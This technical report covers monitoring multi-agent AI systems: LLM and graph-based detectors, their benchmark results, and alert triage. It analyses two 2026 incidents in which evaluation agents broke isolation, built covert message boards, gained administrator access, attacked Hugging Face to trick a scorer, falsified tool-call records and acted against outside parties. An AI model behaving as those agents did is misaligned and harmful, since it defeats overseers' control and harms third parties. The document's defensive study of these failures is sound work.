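Limits on turns, depth and spending can't stop a harmful instruction that fits in one message. First-seen alerts and volume limits don't detect such an instruction when it passes between agents that normally work together. For example, an injected instruction could lead the five-role firm's planner to tell the coder to copy the customer database into a public folder. A detector has to use the message's content to catch this, and preferably also what the other agents were doing at the time.

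Some detectors use a language model to judge the messages. Others convert them into numbers and train a much smaller network to recognise unusual messages.

### Language models as monitors

SentinelAgent, by He and colleagues, compares permitted paths with observed ones and also uses a language model to check what passes along those paths. The input is a graph of the run that includes each agent's role, standing instructions and declared abilities. Each arrow in the graph is labeled with a time, the message or tool arguments, and the reasoning behind them.

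The model compares this graph with the firm's security policy. It looks for agents that act outside their role, messages that change a task without authorisation, and paths whose steps are acceptable one by one but break the policy together. It can then raise an alert, rewrite a message or negotiate with the misbehaving agent. Judging messages separately from agents helps when an honest agent receives a bad instruction. The coder in the example may copy files every day, so it is better to check the planner's message.

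He and colleagues tried SentinelAgent on an email assistant and on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system. It found unauthorised tool use, manipulated prompts and collusion between agents, but two case studies are too few to estimate how often it would miss such problems or raise false alarms. The design also assumes that nobody has compromised the monitor, which is a strong assumption because the monitor reads text that may contain injected instructions. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* that adding language-model defenders gives attackers more targets.

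### Graph neural networks

The alternative starts with an embedding model, which turns each message into a vector (a list of hundreds of numbers). Messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A graph neural network then combines each agent's vector with those of the agents it exchanges messages with. After one layer, the coder's vector includes information from the planner and the reviewer. After two layers, it also includes information from the researcher and the payments agent. This context can distinguish messages with the same words, such as an ordinary "Approved" from a reviewer that has just received code and an odd one from a reviewer that hasn't.

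G-Safeguard, which Wang and colleagues published in 2025, trains such a network on labelled attacks. According to *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026), it takes a graph of the conversation, with each agent's memory as a vector, and labels each agent as an attacker or not. It then cuts the outgoing links of the agents it labels as attackers, so other agents no longer receive their messages.

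A firm rarely has a collection of labelled attacks to train a detector on, and the next attack may not resemble any it has. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained G-Safeguard on prompt injections and tested it on false entries in agents' memory. Its AUC for ranking malicious agents above normal ones averaged about 61%, compared with about 95% on the same kind of attack in their main tests, where it had suitable labels.

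BlindGuard, their own detector, learns only from normal runs. For each agent, it combines the agent's own vector, the average of its neighbours' vectors and the average for the whole system. During training it adds random noise to some agents' vectors and treats those agents as pretend attackers:

noisy vector = original vector + α × (length of the original vector) × (random direction)

where α sets the strength of the noise. The network learns to give normal agents similar vectors and pretend attackers different ones. In use, an agent's score depends on how little it resembles the others, and BlindGuard isolates the agents with the highest scores. On the memory attacks that G-Safeguard had not trained on, BlindGuard's AUC averaged about 76%. That is better than G-Safeguard's 61%, but it still ranks a normal agent above a malicious one about a quarter of the time.

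Pan and colleagues point out that representing a whole message as one vector can hide a short harmful instruction inside a long harmless text. Their detector, XG-Guard, therefore scores each word or part of a word as well as the whole message. It averages the vectors of all agents in a conversation to get the conversation's theme, and scores each agent by its distance from that theme. Instead of using labelled attacks, the researchers pair agents with the theme of a different conversation and train the network to tell the wrong theme from the right one.

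XG-Guard gives the word scores more weight when they agree with the message scores. Replacing this weighting with a plain average lowered the AUC on tool attacks from about 99% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing. XG-Guard can also highlight the words that raised an agent's score, such as "find the personal details". It sometimes highlights punctuation marks too, so an investigator can use the highlights to decide where to start reading, but not as an explanation of the alert.

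### Reconstruction error

Another group of detectors learns to rebuild normal graphs. A neural network compresses each graph into fewer numbers and then tries to recover the original from them. The compressed version can't hold every detail, so the network learns to keep the patterns that recur in normal runs. The reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original graph and the rebuilt one, should then be small for normal graphs and large for unusual ones.

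To keep this invented example with three agents small, each message has only two numbers, which measure how much it concerns prices and how strongly it orders a payment. The researcher normally sends the planner lists of prices, but today's list includes an order to pay a certain account. The error for a message is the sum of the squared differences, and the error for a link is the plain difference.

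| Part of the graph | Observed | Rebuilt | Error |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Researcher's message | (0.7, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.2) | 0.53 |
| Planner's message | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.01 |
| Payments agent's message | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6) | 0.01 |
| Link from researcher to planner | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Link from planner to payments | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Link from researcher to payments | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

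The links look normal because the researcher and the recipient are a permitted pair. The researcher's message has a large error because the network predicted a price list without an order. If the researcher had contacted the payments agent directly, the last link would have been 1 instead of 0, with an error of 0.98. The same detector can therefore detect both odd messages and new pairs, although a declared list or the likelihood scoring described earlier is a simpler way to detect new pairs.

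*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) applies this idea to a graph that changes over time. It makes a separate graph for each round of conversation and uses the earlier rounds to help rebuild the latest one. One decoder rebuilds the messages and another rebuilds the links. GUARDIAN adds up their errors for each agent and removes the agent with the highest total before the next round. In one example, four agents disagreed about a maths problem. GUARDIAN removed a malicious agent and then an honest one that had made a mistake, and the remaining two agreed on the correct answer.

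Removing agents works when all of them are answering the same question. In the five-role firm, removing the payments agent would stop all payments, even if it had only received one bad message.

### Checking a message before delivery

SAIGuard acts on messages instead of removing agents. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, argue that most detectors act too late, because an agent may already have leaked data by the time its output looks suspicious. SAIGuard checks a message before the recipient gets it:

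1. It turns each agent's role, memory, tools and history into a vector.
2. It attaches the waiting message to the vector of the agent that is about to receive it.
3. It passes the vectors through a graph neural network in which each layer stands for one round of messages, so the message's influence spreads to other agents.
4. It tries to rebuild the resulting vector for each agent and for the system as a whole.
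5. It stops the message if any of the errors is too large.

In what the researchers call a simulation, the graph network estimates how the message would spread without running a language model. If the message came from outside, SAIGuard blocks it. If someone altered a message between two honest agents, SAIGuard discards it and prompts the sender to write it again.

To decide which errors are too large, SAIGuard uses the errors from normal runs:

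threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of an error from the median error. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. If normal messages had a median error of 0.02 and a MAD of 0.01, the threshold would be about 0.064, far below the researcher's message in the example, which had an error of 0.53. A few extreme errors in the training data barely move a median but could raise a threshold based on the mean.

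Shi and colleagues check the whole system as well as each agent because small changes can add up. In a pilot with six agents, an attack on one agent changed each agent's vector by at most 3% but changed the whole system's vector by 52%.

### Results on a shared set-up

Shi and colleagues also provide the most recent comparison of several of these detectors. Each team had eight agents and three planted attacks. The agents passed messages along a chain, a tree, a star or random links, and mostly ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The table shows attack success, averaged over the four arrangements, and how often the team still completed its task.

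| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | False memories | Altered messages | Average attack success | Tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 19.3% | 54.1% | 51.2% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 63.8% |
| BlindGuard | 12.5% | 28.1% | 39.8% | 0.8% | 20.3% | 76.1% |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4% | 18.1% | 39.7% | 2.3% | 17.4% | 79.5% |
| XG-Guard | 9.1% | 17.5% | 39.0% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 80.1% |
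| SAIGuard | 8.5% | 9.6% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% | 89.8% |

Three general-purpose graph detectors did worse than all of these, with average attack success between 27% and 31%. GUARDIAN was not in the comparison.

SAIGuard's lead is large, but part of it may come from how the tests handled attacks after SAIGuard detected them. For attacks on an agent, the software replaced the malicious prompt with a benign one. A firm could block a malicious prompt, but it usually wouldn't have a benign version to replace it with. The rival detectors isolated agents, which left fewer to do the task.

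The lead is largest for false memories, where the rivals also did much worse than in earlier papers. *INFA-Guard* (2026), which proposes another graph detector, and two of the papers above also tested G-Safeguard on this kind of attack. All four papers used GPT-4o mini and attacks based on the PoisonRAG data set.

| Source of the result | Attack success without defence | Attack success with G-Safeguard |
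| :- | :- | :- |
| Miao and colleagues | 22.8% | 3.9% |
| Pan and colleagues | 22.3% | 4.5% |
| *INFA-Guard* | 38.3% | 18.0% |
| Shi and colleagues | 51.2% | 39.7% |

G-Safeguard reduced attack success by about four-fifths in two of the papers, but by less than a quarter in the latest one. Different definitions may explain part of the gap, since Pan and colleagues count misbehaving agents while Shi and colleagues count runs in which the attack succeeds. Results for XG-Guard also differ, with attack success of about 4% in its own paper and 39% in Shi and colleagues' tests. A single attack-success figure is therefore weak evidence of how a detector would perform in another system, or even in another laboratory's version of the same test.

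Attack success also reflects both whether the detector found the attack and what happened next. On the false memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the hazardous messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hazardous. If three in eight test messages were hazardous, matching the share of attacks in the set-up, it flagged about 1% of the clean ones. At that rate, 10,000 harmless messages a day would produce about 100 false alarms. Without the simulation step, both percentages were still between 95% and 97%, so SAIGuard could recognise most of these attacks without estimating how they would spread.

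Pan and colleagues' results cover only detection, across 24 combinations of attack and arrangement. G-Safeguard's AUC ranged from 95% to 100%, XG-Guard's from 87% to just under 100%, and BlindGuard's from 56% to 94%. XG-Guard comes close to G-Safeguard without needing labelled attacks. The paper claims that XG-Guard's AUC always exceeds 90%, but it does not in two of the combinations.

Zhou and colleagues report that GUARDIAN's detection rate averaged above 80% and reached 94.7% at best. They mostly tested four agents, with one malicious agent or altered messages on several links. GUARDIAN needed the fewest model calls of the methods they compared, largely because the agents it removes make no more calls. But it may not suit larger teams. In a test where agents spread their own mistakes on maths problems, accuracy fell from 56% with four agents to 46% with seven. A simpler version that ignored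 earlier rounds reached 53% with seven agents.

### False alarms and delay

LumiMAS, from Solomon and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about false alarms because half of its test runs were clean. It rebuilds the sequence of events in a run instead of a communication graph. One network rebuilds operational measurements, such as running time, tokens and tool calls, and another rebuilds the vectors that represent the agents' text. A third network combines the compressed versions of both. The researchers trained the networks on more than 2,000 normal runs of each application.

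The table compares how many faulty and clean runs were flagged by LumiMAS and by GPT-4o, a language model that judged each agent's input and output. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

| Fault | Judge, faulty runs | Judge, clean runs | LumiMAS, faulty runs | LumiMAS, clean runs |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Invented facts | 21% | 6% | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 93% | 11% | 65% | 33% |
| Instructions injected by a user | 90% | 49% | 84% | 24% |
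| Instructions injected by a web page | 97% | 87% | 94% | 6% |
| False entries in a database | 89% | 30% | 61% | 65% |

Neither method is better in every case. The judge was far better at detecting bias and false database entries, where the problem lies in the text's meaning. On the false entries, LumiMAS flagged clean runs slightly more often than faulty ones. Its text-only network flagged 71% of faulty runs and 28% of clean ones, so adding the operational measurements made detection of these entries worse.

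LumiMAS did best at detecting injected web pages, but that attack was unusually easy to detect because the page led the agent to follow one deceptive link after another, making the run long and repetitive. LogBERT, an older method that uses only the order of log entries, did about as well. An injected instruction that led to a single ordinary-looking payment would leave much less evidence in the logs.

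Averaged over all the tests, LumiMAS flagged 77% of faulty runs and 27% of clean ones. A firm with 1,000 clean runs a day would get about 270 false alarms. Solomon and colleagues add a language model that tries to classify each flagged run and can label it harmless. This removes about 60% of the false alarms, which would still leave the firm with more than 100 a day.

LumiMAS can learn normal behaviour without labelled faults, but the researchers set its alert threshold using validation runs, half of which contained faults. Its published error rates therefore depend on having labelled faults. A firm without them would have to set the threshold from normal runs alone, as SAIGuard does, and might get different error rates.

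LumiMAS took 0.057 seconds on average to reach a decision, while the fastest method based on a language model took 8.4 seconds. Training took less than five minutes on a graphics card, or just over an hour on an ordinary processor. The detector usually needs retraining when one of the agents' tools is replaced, but usually not when a task is reworded without changing its meaning. A firm could sensibly run a small detector on everything and use a language model only for flagged runs and the most sensitive messages, such as those to the payments agent. A current model would probably judge better than GPT-4o did, so a firm should repeat the comparison before choosing.

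### How far the results carry

Most of the graph detectors were tested on small teams whose members and links stayed fixed. In larger tests, BlindGuard reduced the success rate of false-memory attacks from 29.5% to 5.6% with 20 agents and from 20.9% to 3.8% with 50, and Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard with up to 80 agents. But adding agents doesn't make the task more varied. In many of these tests, every agent works on the same question, so an agent that writes something different stands out.

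Agents in the five-role firm write about different things, such as invoices for the payments agent and software for the coder, so a detector that compares each agent with the group's average might flag the payments agent simply for doing its job. Comparing each role with its own past messages should work better, at least for roles with enough history. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* applied BlindGuard to a recommender system where some agents had many more links than others, which required replacing part of the detector's network. The adapted detector reduced the damage to user agents only moderately in most settings.

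In these tests, researchers also gave some detectors the number of attackers. Miao and colleagues compromised exactly three agents in each run and had every detector flag the three with the highest scores. Pan and colleagues did the same. This measures whether a detector can rank agents, but not whether it can detect that an attack is happening. In a run with no attackers, it would still flag three uncompromised agents, whereas a firm needs a threshold that usually flags none.

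The researchers created all these attacks themselves, mostly by adapting existing benchmarks to supply false answers, malicious tool instructions or false memories. The attacks changed the content of agents' messages but rarely the recipients. Even GUARDIAN's attacks on communication altered messages on existing links. Good results in these tests therefore don't show that a detector would notice the researcher agent contacting the payments agent, or two agents starting to share a folder. A firm would still need first-seen alerts for those events.

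Nobody appears to have tested any of the seven detectors on a company's live traffic or against an attacker who knew how the detector worked. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that they tested BlindGuard only in simulated environments. The published detection rates are probably too optimistic for attackers who can study the detectors for weak points. Messages that hide a harmful meaning behind ordinary wording can also escape such detectors.

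The choice of language model is another reason for doubt. *PropGuard* (2026), which appeared in May, still used GPT-4o mini with the same four arrangements and similar attacks. *MAS-Guard* (2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.3, but compares its safeguards with prompt defences, an output filter and a general guardrail system, not with the graph detectors.

Newer models may resist more attacks on their own, which would make any detector tested with them look effective. *ChannelGuard* (2026) traced what first stopped each attack in more than 5,700 runs with five models, and found that systems with similar safety scores stopped attacks in different ways. Against tool and memory attacks, GPT-5 relied heavily on a filter run by Microsoft's Azure cloud service, while Claude and Llama mostly resisted on their own. A firm that tests a detector should therefore record whether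 the detector flagged the message, not only whether the attack failed.

The firm should also start with alerts and leave automatic removal switched off. It could replay its old logs, as it would before turning on first-seen alerts, but with a few planted messages added between agents that are permitted to communicate. It could then count how many planted messages the detector finds and how many ordinary messages it flags. The planted messages would be easier to find than a careful attacker's, but the false alarms would come from the firm's real traffic.

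## From alert to response, with the OpenAI incident of 2026 as the case

A false-alarm rate that looks small in a test can still overwhelm a security team once the detector runs on live traffic. Suppose a large firm's agents exchange a million messages a day, of which 10 are harmful. A detector that catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 10 correct alerts a day and about 1,000 false ones. The precision is

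precision = correct alerts / (correct alerts + false alerts) = 9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

Catching all 10 harmful messages would hardly change this result. The false-alarm rate matters far more because it applies to almost a million messages.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
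| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

SAIGuard, which wrongly flagged roughly 1% of clean messages in the test on false memories, would be in the first row.

At five minutes each, 1,010 alerts would take 84 hours to review, more than ten people can manage in a day. A team with time for only 50 alerts a day, picked at random, would find a real one about every second day and miss 95% of the harmful messages. Reviewers would have a 37% chance of reading 100 alerts in a row without finding a real one. After that many false alerts, people tend to start dismissing them after a glance, which security teams call alert fatigue.

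### Grouping, combining and ranking alerts

Grouping alerts that probably have the same cause leaves the team with less to review, since one changed message template can trigger the same false alarm hundreds of times. Suppose the 1,000 false alerts come from 50 workflows and the 10 harmful messages come from two. Grouped by workflow, the team has 52 cases to review, and about 4% of them are real. If the false alerts came from 500 workflows instead, only 0.4% of the cases would be real. Grouping always saves work, but it improves precision only if false alerts cluster more than real ones.

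Grouping also allows a stricter threshold. If an attack involves five harmful messages, a detector that catches half of such messages has a 97% chance of catching at least one. This assumes that the misses are independent, which is optimistic when the messages resemble each other.

Requiring two signals can remove many more false alerts. Suppose a second detector catches 90% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. If its errors were unrelated to the first detector's, requiring both to flag a message would produce about 9 correct alerts and 10 false ones a day, a precision of 47%. But a product launch could easily confuse both detectors. If the second detector also flagged 20% of the first one's false alarms, 200 false alerts a day would remain and precision would be only about 4%. A firm should therefore test the second detector on the first one's false alarms rather than on ordinary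 traffic. A message between a forbidden pair of agents should still trigger an alert on its own.

Ranking alerts by what the receiving agent can do puts the ones that could do the most damage first. Suppose 2% of all messages go to agents that can spend money, but half of the harmful ones do. Among those 20,000 messages, the original detector would raise about 5 correct alerts and 20 false ones, so about 20% of the alerts would be real. A team that can read only 50 alerts a day should start with these 25. The remaining alerts still need occasional sampling, because an attacker could reach a payments agent through an agent that is watched less closely.

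### Responses and their costs

Responses to an alert range from keeping a record to stopping every similar run.

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | What can continue if the alert is real |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Log only | Almost nothing | Everything |
| Notify someone | A few minutes of their time | Everything, until they act |
| Hold one message | A delayed task | Other messages between the two agents |
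| Block the agent pair | Every workflow that needs the pair stops | Contact through other agents or shared files |
| Revoke credentials | Everyone who uses them loses access | Use of other credentials the agent has collected |
| Stop the run | Work since the last saved state | Other runs, and programs the agent left behind |
| Stop all similar runs | Possibly days of work for several teams | Activity on systems outside the firm |

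A response is worth its cost if

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

where *p* is the chance that the alert is real, *L* is the loss the response would prevent, and *C* is its cost if the alert is false. The break-even chance is *C* / (*C* + *L*).

Suppose a harmful payment would cost the firm 10,000 euros. Holding the message costs 20 euros if the alert is false, so holding it is worthwhile whenever the alert has more than a 0.2% chance of being real. Stopping the whole run over a false alert costs 2,000 euros, which raises the break-even chance to 17%. An alert with a 1% chance of being real would therefore justify the hold but not the stop.

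If the hold already prevents 9,000 euros of the loss, stopping the run prevents only the remaining 1,000, and the break-even chance rises to 67%. A firm can therefore automate cheap, reversible responses and use the time they gain to investigate. It should save the evidence before stopping anything, since stopping a sandbox may delete its files.

### Signals and responses at OpenAI

A technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 records the alerts and the decisions that followed in unusual detail. The incident began in training runs and continued in ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full abilities. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, but they all downloaded software from a shared package store using the same credential.

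| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
| :- | :- | :- |
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note in the package store, asking others for a missing file | OpenAI reports none |
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board that grew from such notes, and agents accessing the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a port sweep, a search for network services that accept connections | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
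| 4 and 5 July | Heavy agent activity takes the store down, and monitoring raises an alert | Responders find that agents have gained administrator access, take the store offline and revoke their credentials |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board in the rebuilt store, a day after cyber evaluations resume | None until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents attack the company Hugging Face | Hugging Face stops the attack on its own systems |
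| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual identity-related calls from the store's accounts | Responders start stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere | Responders disable 311 repositories used for messages and block the evaluation |

The new board operated for almost 11 days before the alert on 19 July. That alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, not the messages or the attack. OpenAI acknowledged in its first disclosure that Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the activity on its side.

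Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Neither company's records alone were enough to connect the intrusion to OpenAI, and they made the connection on 20 July by comparing evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found, and its investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's package store.

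The response on 19 July was also slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, at 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used the sensor credentials to disable the sensors, but an alerting system shouldn't keep its credentials where the agents it monitors might reach them.

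Stopping everything took longer still. OpenAI recorded that it had shut down all work with the model family mainly responsible by 23 July, but it found another version running on 29 July. A firm can't be sure it has stopped all its agents without a current list of those running. In August, OpenAI also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

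### The scale of the exchange and the state of the record

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

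The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions, along with a copy of the main message board. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. They also searched the transcripts for the actions that wrote 100 randomly chosen messages, and estimated from this that they had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because sandboxes had been reset. Agents also exchanged some information on outside services.

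At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified to convince the scorer they had solved their tasks as intended. All the falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to recognise. But its automated search missed some known cases, so the true share is probably higher, and METR can't rule out more skilful falsifications.

OpenAI says it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with METR finding the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two organisations may mean different logs or define manipulation differently, but this isn't clear from their reports. A hash chain over the transcripts wouldn't have exposed the false entries, since they were already false when the software recorded them. A second log writer on a separate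 machine could have exposed the substituted commands, provided the agents couldn't reach it too.

The board's own records are also somewhat uncertain. OpenAI copied them on 20 July, a day after agents gained extensive control over the systems that held them. METR saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt in its transcripts, which didn't cover 19 July. METR considers significant changes unlikely. Copying the store's log to write-once storage as agents wrote to the store would have provided much stronger evidence.

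The analysis took six days on site and about $400,000 of computing credits. The investigators relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR worries that their summaries were too charitable to the agents they described. Structured records with times, senders and receivers would have made much of this reconstruction unnecessary.

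### Which detectors would have fired

The 1,200 agents formed about 1.4 million ordered pairs, and no pair was permitted to communicate. Detection therefore avoids the problem of rare events, because agents that should be isolated have no harmless messages to flag by mistake. Any evidence that one agent has read another's text is worth an alert. Several detectors could probably have raised one early, but this is inferred in hindsight, and nobody has tested them on the incident's data.

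| Detector | When it might first have fired | What it would have needed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agents writing to the package store | 20 April, the date of the first known file | A rule that agents may only download |
| One isolated agent reading another's note | 13 May | A log of reads and writes for each agent |
| Surge in the store's activity | 4 July at the latest | A baseline from before the misuse |
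| One agent assigning work to many others | 9 July | Access to the text of the messages |

The second detector, described earlier for undeclared channels, matches readers to writers. It would have needed more than the store's ordinary log, where the agents looked like a single user because they shared one credential. It would also have had to track instances rather than roles. As with other shared caches, OpenAI would have had to exclude files that matched their publishers' versions to avoid false alarms.

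Within a few hours of the main board's first message on 8 July, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages. A surge detector could have flagged this, but one with a baseline learned in June might have treated it as normal, because agents had been using message boards since May. A fixed limit on writes would have been safer.

The fourth detector could have picked out a coordinator, an agent that sent hundreds of assignments to others. The recipients often passed work on, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with the coordinator. By then, any single message should already have been enough to trigger an alert.

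OpenAI's findings also suggest which agents to watch first. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had more time to reason. An alert about a long-running agent with an apparently impossible task therefore deserves a higher rank.

### The decision on 27 June

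On 27 June, the security tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to an evaluation whose agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into the network. The responders knew that supposedly isolated agents were communicating, but the run continued.

OpenAI doesn't explain why. *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the company's report for including no reasoning from employees. The responders may have been looking for an outside intruder and been reassured to find one of the company's own tests. A port sweep is also less surprising in an evaluation of hacking skills. The responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so the alert's precision wasn't the problem. They had to weigh what they would lose by stopping one evaluation against the danger of letting it continue, and they appear to have underestimated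 the danger.

The responders' findings also didn't reach everyone who needed them. When the store failed a week later, the leaders responsible for detection and response didn't know about the message board or how important it was. Their teams repaired the vulnerability and removed the shared credential from new runs, but agents had a new board within a day after the evaluations resumed. If OpenAI had grouped the signals from May, June and July into one case, the communication between agents would have been much harder to overlook. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also treats the observation in May and the alert in June as missed warnings.

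Stopping the run on 27 June might still not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible had been trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and it found a new way to communicate after the store was rebuilt. A later run could have done the same. But a stop would have given OpenAI two weeks before the attack to find out why isolated agents were working together.

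### What OpenAI changed and what it claims

OpenAI plans to monitor identity, network and system activity consistently across its research environments. It is adding sensors on individual machines, decoys that raise an alert when an agent touches them, and automated tests of whether its controls work. It is also building tools to stop every run of a given agent type or evaluation at once.

Other models will read agents' reasoning and actions for signs of trouble, with the goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes. Severe alerts will page someone at any hour. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is working on a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said in November that its monitoring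 covered most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools.

In June the run continued because nobody decided to stop it. Under the new 30-minute rule, it would stop unless someone could rule out a problem. If the rule had applied on 19 July from the moment of the alert, staff would have had to pause the runs by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the 956 secrets. But the rule is practical only if severe alerts are fairly precise. At 1% precision, staff would have to disprove 99 alerts for every real one, with half an hour for each, and would probably soon start approving exceptions. OpenAI hasn't published a false-alarm rate.

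OpenAI also claims the safeguards on its public products would have caught the activity. Its classifiers would have flagged the evaluation's high-risk outputs as unsafe. Its auto-review system, in which another model checks actions that need special permission, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. Its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face.

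The claim about the classifiers is plausible but not very informative. ExploitGym asks agents to write working exploits, so the classifiers would presumably flag an honest attempt too, which is why OpenAI switched them off. The auto-review result is more relevant because it concerns individual actions. But OpenAI tested both auto-review and the monitoring itself, after it knew what to look for, and it doesn't report how often either would have interrupted harmless runs.

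METR's investigation can't confirm these claims because it focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, OpenAI's response or its planned changes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed apart from the redactions it points out. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated key findings. No published independent review covers the decision on 27 June.

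### The UK AI Security Institute's response

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident the same month and responded much faster. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with several models. Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

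On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had tried to add malicious code to a public software project. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had declared an incident, terminated all the runs and isolated the relevant machines. It also disabled internal access to its most capable models.

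Detection was less impressive. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July, up to three days before the alert, and was caught by general security monitoring, not by a system designed to follow the evaluation. One agent also left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub, inviting other agents with the same task to cooperate. Later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. A record of messages inside AISI's systems would not have captured this exchange, and because the agents had open internet access, a visit to GitHub would hardly have stood out.

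AISI's decision was probably easier than OpenAI's on 27 June. Its staff quickly found an attempt to harm an outside project, while OpenAI's responders had apparently found only internal activity. Even so, AISI stopped every related run before it knew how many had misbehaved, and reviewed the rest afterwards. It is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block unauthorised actions during an evaluation.

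## What NIST SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 ask for

OpenAI and AISI set their own rules for monitoring and stopping agents. A firm that wants an outside auditor to judge its logs and alerts usually has to relate them to an established security standard, such as NIST SP 800-53 or ISO/IEC 27001. Both are widely used and predate the spread of AI agents.

### A catalogue and a management standard

SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control is a requirement, such as protecting audit logs, and many have numbered enhancements that make them stricter. For example, AU-9(3) is the third enhancement of AU-9. The latest version is release 5.2.0, from August 2025, according to NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020).

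No system needs every control, so NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) sorts them into baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. US federal agencies start from the baseline for their system and adapt it, and other organisations can use the baselines voluntarily. Release 5.2.0 didn't change the baselines, according to NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that NIST still updates.

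Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AU-5, for example, requires an alert when logging fails, but the organisation decides who receives the alert and how quickly. These choices become part of the control, so an auditor can hold the organisation to them. *Audit and Accountability (AU)*, from FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, reprints all 56 controls and enhancements in the audit family but fills in the blanks for only two. An organisation that promised an alert within 30 days would formally meet AU-5, so an auditor should judge the chosen values as well as compliance with them.

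ISO/IEC 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and firms can get a certificate for meeting it. A firm assesses its risks, chooses controls to reduce them, and compares its choices with the 93 controls in Annex A of the 2022 edition. Its Statement of Applicability lists the chosen controls and gives reasons for leaving out any others. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 27002, gives guidance on each control, but the certificate doesn't require a firm to follow all of it. The certificate covers only a stated scope, so a partner should check that the scope includes the firm's agents.

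NIST publishes a comparison of the two standards but warns against treating matched controls as equivalent.

### Which events to record

AU-2 requires a firm to list the types of event it will log and explain why those types are enough to investigate an incident. AU-12 requires the system to produce those records. Both controls are in all three baselines.

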